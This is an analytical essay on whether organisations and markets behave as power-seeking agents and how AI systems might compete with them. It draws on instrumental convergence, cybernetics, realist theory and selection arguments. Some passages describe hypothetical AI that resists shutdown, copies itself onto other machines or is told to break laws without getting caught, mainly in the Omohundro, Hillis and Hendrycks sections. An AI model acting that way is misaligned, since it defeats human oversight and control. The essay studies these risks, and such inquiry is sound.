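# Do states, companies and markets already act as power-seeking agents, and how would AI systems compete with them?

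## What it means to call an organisation a power-seeking agent

Companies lobby legislatures, states build up armies, and public agencies sometimes carry on for decades after the problem they were created to solve has gone. From outside, they all seem to want power. This resemblance interests people who study artificial intelligence because they worry that a sufficiently capable AI system (a machine that acts towards goals, whether it is one model or many copies working together) would try to stay switched on and gather resources, whatever its designers intended. If companies and states already behave this way, such a machine would be joining an existing competition for power. Otherwise, the comparison is misleading, and a machine that did seek power would be something new.

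It is more useful to ask whether calling a company an agent helps predict its behaviour than whether the company "really" wants anything. If we assume that a soft-drinks maker facing a sugar tax wants to protect its sales, we can predict that it will lobby against the tax, and we will probably be right, even without knowing who works there. Assuming that it wants power leads to further predictions that could easily be wrong, for instance that it will keep gathering political allies after the tax has failed, at some cost to its profits and before anyone has thought of a use for them.

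Here, an organisation is a body with members, rules and a way of deciding, such as a company, a state or the United Nations. The wheat market has rules, and its prices respond to a failed harvest faster than most ministries could, but it has no board, no vote and nobody who can commit it to a course of action. The word *institution* covers both organisations and markets. When a company turns down an offer, somebody has compared that offer with the alternatives on the company's behalf, but nobody does this for the wheat market when the price of wheat goes up. This is true even though statements such as "the market wants lower interest rates" sometimes predict well. An argument about how boards plan for survival therefore does not apply to markets, which matter here mainly as the setting in which companies thrive or fail.

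### Agents

The predictive test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. In his method, quoted in the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, we treat the object as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything whose behaviour can be predicted this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". A good chess computer passes the practical test set out in the course notes in Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, because the stance predicts its behaviour successfully and is the most efficient way of doing so.

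*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) similarly defines an agent as anything whose behaviour it is useful to describe as the pursuit of goals, and this is the definition to keep in mind. In the paper's example, a driver who sees someone walking straight up to a crosswalk does far better to infer that the person means to cross than to calculate from their leg movements where they will be in five seconds. Korinek and Balwit extend the idea to companies, universities and governments. They accept that the line between agents and non-agents is fluid, since a robot may be an agent while it is operating and a piece of metal once it is recycled for scrap.

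On this definition it is cheap to call a company an agent, though it isn't free. The description has to beat its rivals. A licensing office may follow its rule book so closely that the rule book forecasts its decisions better than any talk of goals, and with a small family firm it may be simplest to ask what the owner wants. The answer can also change with the occasion: the same company might look like one agent in a takeover battle and like a crowd of quarrelling departments when it draws up next year's budget. (Whether an organisation can form goals of its own, distinct from those of its members, is a harder matter; philosophers who think so speak of *group agents*.)

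Korinek and Balwit point out that one can work out what an agent will do from its full set of goals, and infer its goals from what it does. This means that some goal can always be found to fit what an organisation has already done. If a company bought its rival, we can say it wanted power, and if it let the rival go, we can say it was saving its strength for a bigger purchase. A claim that an organisation seeks power therefore has content only if it predicts something the organisation will do that other descriptions would not lead us to expect. The definition of an agent does not provide such a prediction. Korinek and Balwit's examples of goals are profit for a business, education and research for a university, and the safety and well-being of citizens for a government. They do not include power, so a further argument is needed to show that organisations seek it.

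### Power and persistence

Power here means the range of outcomes an agent could bring about if it chose to. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a version of this definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), where an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. His version allows for the fact that few agents can guarantee anything. A state's army gives it power in this sense even if the state never deploys it.

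One agent's power also does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could change the toppings by proposing different ones. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Rival companies are seldom so deferential. When agents want different things and will not give way, one can get its outcome only if the others cannot block it, so seeking power means, at least in part, taking it from others.

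An agent might seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power keeps more outcomes open and the agent's favourite is more likely to be among them. Suppose an agent has two options: one lets it choose later among outcomes a, b and c, and the other leads only to d. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals treats every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely. Outcome d comes first in 6 of the 24 possible rankings. In the other 18, the agent prefers the first option because at least one of a, b and c beats d, so the probability that it prefers that option is 18/24, or 3/4. More generally, if one option keeps m outcomes open and the other keeps n different ones, the agent prefers the first with probability m/(m + n). With nineteen outcomes against one, that is 95 per cent.

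The result in this example depends entirely on the observer's ignorance of the agent's goals. Tarsney's formal treatment assumes the same ignorance, with every outcome equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and he says plainly that he has not argued that the goals of real AI agents are close to random. The assumption looks even worse for organisations, because we usually know something about what they are for. An observer who knows that a charity exists to bring about d should expect it to choose d, however many other options that rules out.

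Persistence is separate from power. An organisation persists if it continues to exist as the same organisation, whatever happens to its members. A dormant company with a registered address and no staff persists but can do almost nothing. A campaign group that merges into a larger one may gain far more influence for its cause by ceasing to exist. Usually, though, persistence and power go together. On Tarsney's analysis, survival is very nearly a special case of power, because a destroyed agent has only one available future, while a surviving agent could have much the same future by doing nothing and can also choose others.

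Seeking power is also different from maximising it. A *power-maximiser* takes whichever available option leaves it with the most power. Many organisations gather power when it is easy to get and likely to be useful. But a company that pays its spare cash out as a dividend, for example, is not maximising its power when it does so.

### Why different goals might call for the same means

Power comes in through a further argument called *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) would find the same means useful, including survival and power. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave an early version, in which sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be there unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's accompanying talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk*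 (2009), uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving or stealing, the robot will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off and so actions that let this happen score very badly by its own standard. It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself, because extra machines would help it play.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard form of the claim: some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return helps most people in modern societies pursue their goals,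 whatever those are, but he observed that no one would say humans have a drive to do it. Similarly, a company may guard its credit rating carefully without feeling any urge to do so.

In a later post on the blog of his think tank, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro wrote that the same logic applies to any system trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. This is plausible up to a point, since organisations as different as a hospital, an orchestra and an arms manufacturer all need to stay solvent.

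But staying solvent is a long way from seeking power without limit, and the argument weakens over that distance. Bostrom himself noted that agents in competition with others of similar strength may find that further expansion doesn't repay its cost. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Instrumental convergence tells us most, he argues, about agents with a good shot at absolute or nearly absolute power. It may tell us rather little about agents in a crowded world where grabbing power is dangerous and rules out other good things, and he describes that crowded world as much like the human one today. That is where companies and states live. (Some philosophers doubt the claim about power altogether: Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that randomly chosen desires favour certain means, such as keeping one's desires intact, but on Tarsney's reading does not count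 power-seeking among them.)

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation fits awkwardly with an agency that outlives its purpose. He argues that an agent has reason to survive because it could then do more towards its goals. An agency that has finished its job has no such reason, unless it can never be quite certain that it has finished. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it keeps using resources to recount them, because each check makes it slightly more certain and it has no other goal to pursue. An agency set up to wipe out a crop pest could keep its inspectors in the field for the same reason, though a more ordinary explanation is that the inspectors want to keep their jobs.

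### Whose aim is it?

Saying that an organisation seeks power can mean three different things, and arguments on this subject often switch between them. The organisation may aim at power for itself. Its leaders may aim at power for themselves and use the organisation to get it. Or the organisation may behave in ways that gain it power, even if nobody aims at it, because organisations that behaved otherwise have disappeared.

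Economists have long studied the claim about leaders as a problem of delegation. In Korinek and Balwit's summary of that work, one party (the "principal") gives another (confusingly, the "agent") a task, their goals differ, and the principal cannot fully observe whether the agent has served her interests or abused the discretion she allowed. One example is a chief executive who buys a competitor mainly to run a bigger company. The purchase looks like corporate expansion, but it may leave the shareholders, who are supposed to be the principals, poorer.

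The claim about disappearance rests on *selection*, the process by which some organisations or traits spread and others vanish through differences in survival, growth or imitation. Imagine a thousand companies that draw lots to set their cash reserves, giving 500 ample reserves and 500 thin ones. Each recession bankrupts half the remaining companies with thin reserves but none with ample ones. After five recessions, about 16 companies with thin reserves remain, alongside all 500 with ample ones. An observer would conclude that companies are prudent, even though they set their reserves by chance. The survivors are *as-if maximisers*, which means they behave as if they were pursuing a goal, but only because rivals that behaved differently are gone. Selection favoured caution in this example, and real competition won't necessarily favour power.

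Omohundro's talk gives a version of the selection argument, in which markets and evolution tend to remove inconsistent preferences because rivals can make money out of them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles and waste fuel. But markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting, which is a reason to doubt how far the argument reaches. Omohundro adds that when a collective agent behaves irrationally as a whole, the cause is often a conflict between parts that each behave sensibly. A company can drift, for instance, while each department competently defends its own budget.

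A takeover bid shows how the three claims differ. Suppose a buyer offers to purchase a company, dissolve it, and move its directors into grander jobs elsewhere. If the company aims at its own power, we should expect it to resist even on those terms. If the directors have been pursuing power for themselves, we should expect them to accept. The selection claim gives little guidance about a single bid, particularly one unlike the pressures that weeded out the company's rivals, because it describes what a population of companies will look like after many such episodes. The claims also call for different remedies. Replacing the leaders would solve a problem caused by their ambition, but would change much less if competition were the cause. More than one claim can be true of the same organisation, since competition may well promote ambitious people. A company's lobbying or a state's rearmament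 fits all three claims, so neither can be taken as proof of any one of them.

Four views of organisations and AI build on these ideas. The first is that companies and states are already artificial agents with aims of their own, and that a machine intelligence (a highly capable AI system) would be another competitor. The second is that competition makes organisations seek power whatever their members want. Others reply that an organisation is a coalition of people and can do nothing without them, so a machine that didn't depend on people would be a different kind of rival. A fourth group expects AI to gain power inside companies and governments as people there hand over more of the work and the decisions, and so doubts that there will be two opposing sides. The disagreements are about whether an organisation can have one set of goals, what competition rewards, how long organisations have lasted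 and whether they expanded when they could, whether AI systems seek power, and how a contest for control would go.

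## The view that organisations are already artificial agents with aims of their own

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by asking why a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, should not count as having artificial life. He thought people had gone further by building the state, "an Artificiall Man" that was larger and stronger than the natural kind and existed to protect it. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman takes this description literally, arguing that the state is an artificial agent because it acts in the world on a scale no person could match.

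Hobbes wanted the state, his Leviathan, to be a machine that would keep working no matter who was in charge, even fools. Runciman thinks modern states and companies resemble robots because they work this way too. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, yet much the same blueprint has made both rich. He does not extend the comparison to ancient Rome, because its institutions could not easily be copied elsewhere. Hobbes also thought groups were usually stupider than their members, and Runciman's opening chapter rejects the label "artificial intelligence" for the Leviathan, although Blake Smith's review of the book in *Literary Review* uses it to describe Runciman's view of states and corporations.

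This account explains well how organisations become powerful and outlast their members, but it barely addresses whether they have aims. Runciman defines agency as the ability to act, and he notes that a thermostat acts without knowing what it is doing or why. If a state fights a war because its king wants one, the state is supplying the strength to pursue the king's goal.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, tries to show that organisations have aims of their own. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) starts from a leading AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A company does both. It holds some of its knowledge in databases and most in the heads and skills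 of its staff. It reasons partly through fixed business processes and partly by having colleagues check a manager's decision against the company's priorities before anyone acts on it.

Kuipers's best example is Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He argues that this would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent, though he grants that a tiny firm is effectively the same agent as the people who created it. He accepts that the episode could also be described as a fight among senior managers, but replies that companies make decisions through such fights, much as competing signals in a brain determine which neuron fires. The example shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the managers who beat him. Meeting the textbook definition of an agent doesn't show this either, because a thermostat also meets it.

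Kuipers makes a bolder claim about power. He says that increasing shareholder value really means increasing the company's assets and therefore its power, so a company must persuade its shareholders to leave their money where it is. But serving shareholders and gathering power sometimes call for opposite decisions. A company gives up power when it pays out its spare cash, while its shareholders gain if they can invest the money better elsewhere. We need evidence about what companies do to know which goal they favour.

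### How an organisation might escape everyone's control

The inventor and computer scientist Danny Hillis has the fullest account of how organisations could come to have aims that nobody chose. Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, wrote that people designed governments, corporations and NGOs to serve them, but that these bodies "have developed goals of their own". He set out the mechanism at greater length in a talk, *Emergences* (2019), and in an essay from the same year, *The First Machine Intelligences*. In the essay he calls large organisations hybrid superintelligences, meaning networks of people and information technology that can know more and plan better than any individual. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, denies that this puts a company in the same class as a superintelligent machine.)

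In his account, companies once struggled to grow very large because they couldn't hold together. Then the telephone let them fill skyscrapers with people who did nothing but call other people in the same company, and computers made coordination easier still. As machines took over more decisions, employees lost the freedom to bend the rules. A clerk could once ignore a senseless or unkind policy, but now software enforces it, and she may be unable to solve a customer's problem even if she wants to. A large company can also follow the details of bills going through Congress in a way no citizen can, and it can invest what it gains in better computers, which help it gain more.

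Hillis concludes that no group is in charge of an organisation, whether founders, shareholders, employees or customers. The organisation's goals lie in its policies, incentives and habits. An oil company staffed by people who care about the environment may still cut corners on environmental safety because its incentives reward earnings. When Hillis complimented a chief executive on his company's gift to a relief effort, the executive replied that the company had decided to do more things like that to make its brand more likeable.

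The audience at Hillis's talk doubted that much of this was new. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cited the East India Company, which had trained its clerks to write and calculate so uniformly that any one could replace another. Hillis answered that the East India Company couldn't check that everyone was following a policy, whereas Google can. That seems right as a matter of degree, but it doesn't fit his conclusion well. Software that employees cannot override makes a company more obedient to whoever sets the policy, which should, if anything, strengthen the board.

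An organisation can also produce something without aiming at it. Hillis cites the conspiracy-theory groups on Facebook, which grew out of the company's business model without anyone there deciding to encourage them. If these groups drove advertisers away, we should expect a company that wanted the groups to protect them, and one that wanted advertising revenue to drop them.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who was also there, suggested a pattern that is easier to check. He said a small restaurant wants to make money and survive, but a huge chain also tries to control its surroundings, including the regulations it works under. This could be because companies want more power as they grow, but profit alone would predict the same pattern. If a rule cost every restaurant $1,000 a year, a chain with 5,000 branches would pay $5 million, so it could spend $1 million fighting the rule and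 still come out ahead, while a single restaurant could not. To show that the chain wants power for more than profit, we would need to find it buying influence even when that is unprofitable.

### Ashby's law

Hillis argues that individuals can't control large organisations because of the law of requisite variety, a mathematical result from cybernetics (the study of control and self-regulation). In his talk, he said that to control something, you need as many states as it has. A company has vastly more states than a person can keep track of.

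The theorem is narrower. W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described a game in which the world makes one of r possible moves, called disturbances, and a regulator answers with one of c responses. Each pairing fixes an outcome. Suppose no response produces the same outcome against two different disturbances. A given outcome can then occur at most c times, once for each response, so the r disturbances must lead to at least r/c different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, even a perfect regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below three without a wider range of responses.

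That starting assumption often doesn't hold for real regulators. Ashby showed that if each response gives the same outcome against k different disturbances, the minimum falls to r/(kc). He also counted a regulator as successful if it keeps the outcome within an acceptable range, even if much else is uncontrolled. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, subtracts a further term for buffering, which absorbs part of a disturbance without any response from the regulator, as thick walls do for a house.

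A thermostat can keep a living room near 20 degrees with only two responses, boiler on and boiler off, even though the house has more possible states than anyone could count. It responds to a cold night and an open window in the same way, by turning the boiler on when the room cools, and it doesn't need to control the furniture. Ashby's law still applies, and the thermostat fails in a heatwave because neither response cools the room. But the law covers only the disturbances that threaten the chosen outcome. Hillis similarly concedes in his essay that a controller only needs to model the states that matter for its own goals, which removes most of the support for the unqualified claim in his talk.

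Ashby's law of requisite variety is still useful here, because companies respond to attempts to control them. Suppose a company's lawyers can devise 200 schemes for avoiding a tax, and the tax office has ten countermeasures. If no countermeasure has the same effect on two schemes, the office will face at least 20 different results when it wanted one. If each countermeasure defeats 20 schemes, as a broadly worded rule against avoidance might, ten could be enough. Ashby's law is therefore a reason to write broad rules and to expect trouble with narrow ones, but it doesn't show that control is hopeless.

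Ashby wrote that, so far as Hitler's own power of regulation was concerned, his control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", which seems to support Hillis. On the next page, though, Ashby describes a controller who only names the target and leaves a regulator to deal with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome. A chief executive with thousands of capable and obedient staff is roughly in this position. Whether the staff are obedient is the old problem of delegation, which a theorem about variety can't settle. Nor would a lack of control be enough to show that a company has goals, since nobody controls the weather either and we don't attribute goals to it.

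### International organisations that widen their missions

International organisations are a cleaner test than companies of whether organisations have aims of their own, because governments create them for stated purposes and they have no shareholders seeking profit. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore complained that their colleagues had explained at length why states create these bodies but had paid little attention to what they did afterwards. Their book *Rules for the World* (2004) argues that international organisations are bureaucracies, not mere instruments of states, and that their authority to make rules gives them autonomy, which lets them expand in ways their creators never intended.

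One of Barnett and Finnemore's cases is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that have difficulty with their foreign payments. In their account, the Fund used its expertise to push further into national economies. If the Fund's economists conclude that a country keeps running out of foreign currency because its government overspends, for example, the Fund could have reason to involve itself in fuel subsidies and public pensions. The finance minister will find it hard to object, since the Fund is the recognised authority on the subject. This can happen without anyone at the Fund craving power, as long as the staff take their own analysis seriously and governments defer to it.

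A review of *Rules for the World* in the *Central European Journal of International and Security Studies* goes further, and describes the book's organisations as almost rational actors that shape how others see the world in order to keep their authority and power. The book's two other cases are weak evidence for that reading at best. The UN's refugee agency redefined who counted as a refugee and took up repatriation, but the governments that funded it were also pressing for refugees to go home, so the change may reflect dependence as much as ambition. During the first weeks of the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Secretariat failed to recommend an intervention, when an organisation bent on expanding would presumably have asked for a bigger mission. Barnett and Finnemore can explain the failure, because they also argue that bureaucracies become obsessed with their own rules. Their case for autonomy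 is therefore stronger than any case for power-seeking, since an organisation can stray from its creators' wishes by doing too little.

### If organisations have their own aims, why are people better off?

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, discussing Hillis's talk with him, agreed that organisations tend to have power and goals separate from those of individuals. But she said people became healthier and safer as organisations grew, and she saw no reason in principle why the two sets of goals had to conflict. Runciman similarly points out that life expectancy has more than doubled in the past two centuries, and he gives modern states and corporations part of the credit for what he calls the First Singularity. The physicist Seth Lloyd objected that the average person in England had become shorter, worse fed and shorter-lived between 1730 and 1850, as factories took people out of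 the countryside. He gave no figures, but if he was even partly right, the change harmed many people who did not live to benefit from it.

Hillis replied that it was a matter of the balance of power. People can still influence what organisations do, but he thought technology had done more to help large corporations coordinate and gather resources than to help individuals influence them. Gopnik asked why the balance should tip now, when the telegraph had taken messages from the speed of a fast horse to the speed of light. Hillis said his "now" included the telegraph and the railways. This weakened his argument, because if the shift in power has been under way since the railways, most of the improvement in people's lives happened during it.

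The psychologist Tom Griffiths had a better reply to Gopnik. He argued that a company may pursue the same objective as its predecessors, only more effectively, and that this can matter a great deal because incompetence used to protect people from the consequences of pursuing that objective fully.

I doubt we can tell from rising welfare whether organisations seek power, because an organisation that needed people would have reason to look after them whatever its aims were.

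Hillis says that governments and corporations could not function without people and so must keep them cooperative. Kuipers sketches a dystopia along these lines, in which humans, like chickens or dairy cows, don't face extinction but live in subjection. He thinks it is avoidable, partly because American courts let boards consider workers and the wider community when they can justify this by long-term value to shareholders. Cases where looking after people stops being useful would be revealing. Kuipers imagines the extreme case, a financial company with no human workers or even shareholders.

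### Whose side would machines take?

Hillis's essay considers how superintelligences built purely from information technology would interact with the hybrid kind, and imagines four scenarios. In one, states control the machines, so that American and Chinese systems compete for resources on behalf of their countries. The machines might also influence their governments, for instance to get more of the state's resources. In another, companies control the machines. Hillis thought this was closer to what was happening in 2019, because for-profit corporations already owned the most powerful systems. He expected companies to become more powerful than states if they could keep the machines' goals aligned with their own.

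In both scenarios the main rivals are still states and companies, now better equipped. A machine that acted solely in its own interest would be a new competitor. Hillis expects it to regard people as minor annoyances or useful tools, and to see states and corporations as possible threats to its existence. He thinks states would find it awkward to deal with, since their authority covers a territory and a machine might exist "in the cloud". This is less persuasive given Runciman's point that the cloud consists of data centres, which are as tangible as the computer he was writing on. A government that can send police to a building has some control over what runs inside, though less if copies are running in other countries. Runciman worries instead that states, corporations and machines might cooperate and leave people out, because they have more in common with one another than with us.

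In Hillis's hopeful scenario, machines would work for humanity as a whole and give individuals the knowledge and processing power that only states and corporations have now. He calls this plausible because people have some choice in what they build. But he also says that most of the building happens inside organisations whose goals nobody fully controls. For his scenario to come about, those organisations would have to build machines that weakened their own position.

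## The view that competition makes organisations seek power whatever their members want

A company that deliberately weakened its own position might not last long. On this view, that is enough to explain why organisations seem to want power, even if a company has no aims of its own and its directors aren't ambitious. Economists developed this kind of argument for companies around 1950, and other writers have since applied similar reasoning to states, whole societies and AI systems.

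### Companies

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, questioned the textbook assumption that companies maximise their profits. A company choosing between two plans can't know what either will earn. If one plan has both a higher average return and a greater risk of heavy losses, it makes no sense to ask which is the "maximum". Alchian proposed that economists look instead at which companies survive in the market.

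Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling, even though none of them planned their route. Those travellers were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol is moved to another road, some of the stranded travellers will set off again, and the pattern of traffic will change without anyone changing route.

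Similarly, an industry can respond to an event even if no company in it does. Suppose 50 factories use ten workers per machine and another 50 use six, for an average of eight. If wages then rise and bankrupt 30 of the factories that use ten, the average among the survivors falls to about 7.1, even though every surviving owner can truthfully tell a researcher that he hasn't changed his workforce. Alchian thought that real companies copy whatever their successful rivals seem to have in common, such as a conventional mark-up, rather than acting at random, and that they sometimes find something better by copying badly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

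To survive competition, a company needs only to make a profit, which may be well below the highest it could make. Alchian compared this to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection helps to validate the hypothesis that companies maximise profits, because the hypothesis sums up the conditions for survival (quoted in Luo 2009, *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*). Stephen Enke, whom Luo also quotes, had argued in 1951 that this should hold if companies compete actively and aren't a set of isolated monopolies, because the long-run survivors will then be those that have come close to the best possible position through luck or skill.

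The difference between Alchian and Friedman is therefore partly about how hard the competition is. A bakery whose loaves cost £2 to make can survive while the going price is £2.50, even if a better-run bakery could make them for £1.60. It can't survive for long once the better-run bakery opens next door and charges £1.80. (Later formal models support Friedman's conclusion only under some conditions.)

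Edith Penrose objected that market selection presupposes competition, and she asked what would generate competition if nobody sought profit. HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, a short history of the dispute, reports Alchian's reply that she had confused the profits companies intend to make with those they realise. His reply deals with motives but doesn't explain where competitive pressure comes from. Israel Kirzner added that prices result from what companies do, so companies that behave in the "wrong" way might keep making profits and survive.

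Even long survival is poor evidence that a company has been well run. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the loser of the first toss draws level. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. We can't infer anything from a company's having lasted a century unless we know how many companies started out with it.

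The market rewards a company for profit rather than power, so it rewards buying up rivals or cultivating politicians only to the extent that doing so is profitable. A company that spent heavily on influence it never used would be at much the same disadvantage as the factories with too many workers.

### States

Power matters more directly to a state, because one that loses a war may lose its independence. Kenneth Waltz borrowed the economists' reasoning for *Theory of International Politics* (1979), in which states face one another much as companies do in a market. No higher authority settles their disputes or protects them, so each has to look after itself. An older tradition, led by Hans Morgenthau, had traced conflict partly to a human lust for power. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz credited Morgenthau with also recognising that when people compete for scarce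 goods and nobody can arbitrate, a struggle for power will follow even if there is nothing evil in what they want.

Waltz assumed that states want at least to survive, and he thought their first concern was to keep their position, not to maximise their power. He expected competition to make them more alike, since a state that ignores what works for its rivals puts itself at risk. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the major continental powers copied the Prussian military staff system, while Britain and the United States, which were further from the danger, did not. Waltz also observed that few states die compared with companies. If he was right, competition must change states mainly through imitation, because elimination is too rare.

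John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). According to The National Interest's review, *The Best Defense*, theorists of this school agree that the absence of a sovereign makes states accumulate power, but disagree about whether states settle for enough of it or want as much as they can get. Mearsheimer thinks they want as much as they can get, and he derives this from five assumptions:

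1. No authority stands above states, a condition that political scientists call anarchy.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain what another intends.
4. Survival is the primary goal of every great power.
5. Great powers are rational, in that they think strategically about how to survive.

None of these assumptions is that states are aggressive. Suppose a state has armed itself just enough to hold off a neighbour that is able to attack and may want to, now or under its next government. Nobody will come to help if it does. The state cares about survival above everything else and can foresee the danger, so it wants a margin of safety. But it can't know how strong the neighbour will be in twenty years, so it can't tell how large a margin would be enough. It could stop worrying only if no rival could threaten it. The neighbour reasons in the same way,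 and sees every addition to the first state's margin as a danger to itself.

Mearsheimer concludes that great powers try to dominate their own region, since he thinks the oceans make world domination practically impossible. A state that maximises power can still be patient about attacking, because losing a war would leave it with less power.

The weakest step in the argument is from wanting a margin of safety to wanting as much power as possible. This step assumes that extra power keeps making a state safer, but it won't if the state's growth frightens its neighbours into an alliance against it. "Defensive" realists base their reply on this. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, called the theory "a major theoretical advance" but thought it too pessimistic about how states behave.

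Mearsheimer's argument also assumes more about states than Alchian's does about companies. The travellers leaving Chicago didn't have to reason about petrol, whereas Mearsheimer's states have a goal and think about how to reach it. His derivation is a case of instrumental convergence in a dangerous setting, and it assumes that a state can have a goal. To drop that assumption, he would need evidence that states which failed to gather power disappeared.

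The sociologist Charles Tilly offered evidence of roughly this kind for Europe. In 1975 he counted some 500 more or less independent political units there in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He explained the decline by arguing that "war made the state, and the state made war". A ruler who wanted to fight needed soldiers and money, so he needed officials to assess and collect taxes, and he had to disarm the local strongmen who might otherwise collect the money themselves. Much of this administration remained after the war and made the next one easier to pay for. Rulers who couldn't raise enough lost ground to those who could.

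Tilly's 1985 essay *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* compares state-making to a protection racket, because rulers charged their subjects for defence against dangers that the rulers had often created. In his account, nobody set out to design the modern state; rulers wanted to win wars, and tax offices were a by-product. But Tilly's figures include states that disappeared without being conquered. A duchy could vanish because its heiress married a king or its leaders negotiated a union, and a weak state could survive because each of its strong neighbours preferred to leave it independent rather than let the other take it.

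### Whole societies

Competition can also strip away things that nobody wanted to lose. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes how this happens when a competition rewards one thing and someone finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others must follow or drop out. In the end, everyone's relative position is roughly the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up.

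One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats that spend their spare time on art. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer members in each generation. The advantage can be small. If the sect starts as one rat in a hundred and leaves 10 per cent more surviving offspring per generation than the artists, it will be the majority after 49 generations. No rat has to dislike art for this to happen. Alexander sees the same pattern in sweatshops whose owners would like to pay more, and in countries that buy missiles because their neighbours do.

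Rivals in an arms race gain weapons, which are a form of power, but competing clothing companies gain only lower costs. A company that cuts wages to the minimum and still barely breaks even has sacrificed a good deal without becoming powerful. Alexander's argument is therefore broader than the claim that organisations seek power, and it can be true even where they don't.

Alexander gives four reasons why the world is not already much worse: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy people, and coordination through laws and social rules. In his example, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't cut wages so far that its workers leave, or quality so far that Americans stop buying. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to pay enough to keep its workers. He expects technology to weaken the other restraints too, although he allows that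 it could also help people coordinate.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that everyone is completely selfish. It argues that the outcome would change if people were only 95 per cent selfish. This is more convincing for some of his cases than others. A decent factory could survive if most shoppers would pay slightly more for its shirts. But slightly generous rats on a full island would still lose to the sect, unless they used their generosity to feed other artists or punish defectors.

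Moloch is a figure of speech, and Alexander wrote that treating the system as an agent shows how far it is from being one. The philosopher Nick Land takes the idea much more literally. His essay *Machinic Desire* (1993) describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by something artificial and intelligent, which has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. On this view, capital is the agent, and companies and people are its materials. It is hard to know what evidence would count against this. To count as an agent on the predictive test, capital would have to do something that we couldn't already explain by companies competing for profit, and Land's claim doesn't specify what that would be.

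### AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the argument to AI systems. He argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Selection requires three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The first is variation, and he expects many AI systems with different goals and abilities because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. The second is retention, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones, as they do when developers modify an existing system or reuse its training data. The third is differential fitness, meaning that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks measures the speed of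 selection in generations, and he thinks AI systems could eventually go through many within minutes.

In one of his illustrations, some companies instruct their AI systems never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The lax systems have more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies copy them. Suppose there are 50 strict systems and 50 lax ones, and companies make twelve copies of a lax system for every ten of a strict one. The next generation contains 50 strict systems and 60 lax ones, so the lax share rises from 50 to about 54.5 per cent.

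The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the formal basis for the three conditions, separates two causes of such a change:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait (1 for a lax system and 0 for a strict one), w is the number of copies a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the average difference between a system and its copies. The first term measures selection, and in this example it is 0.05/1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points. The second term is zero because the copies are exact.

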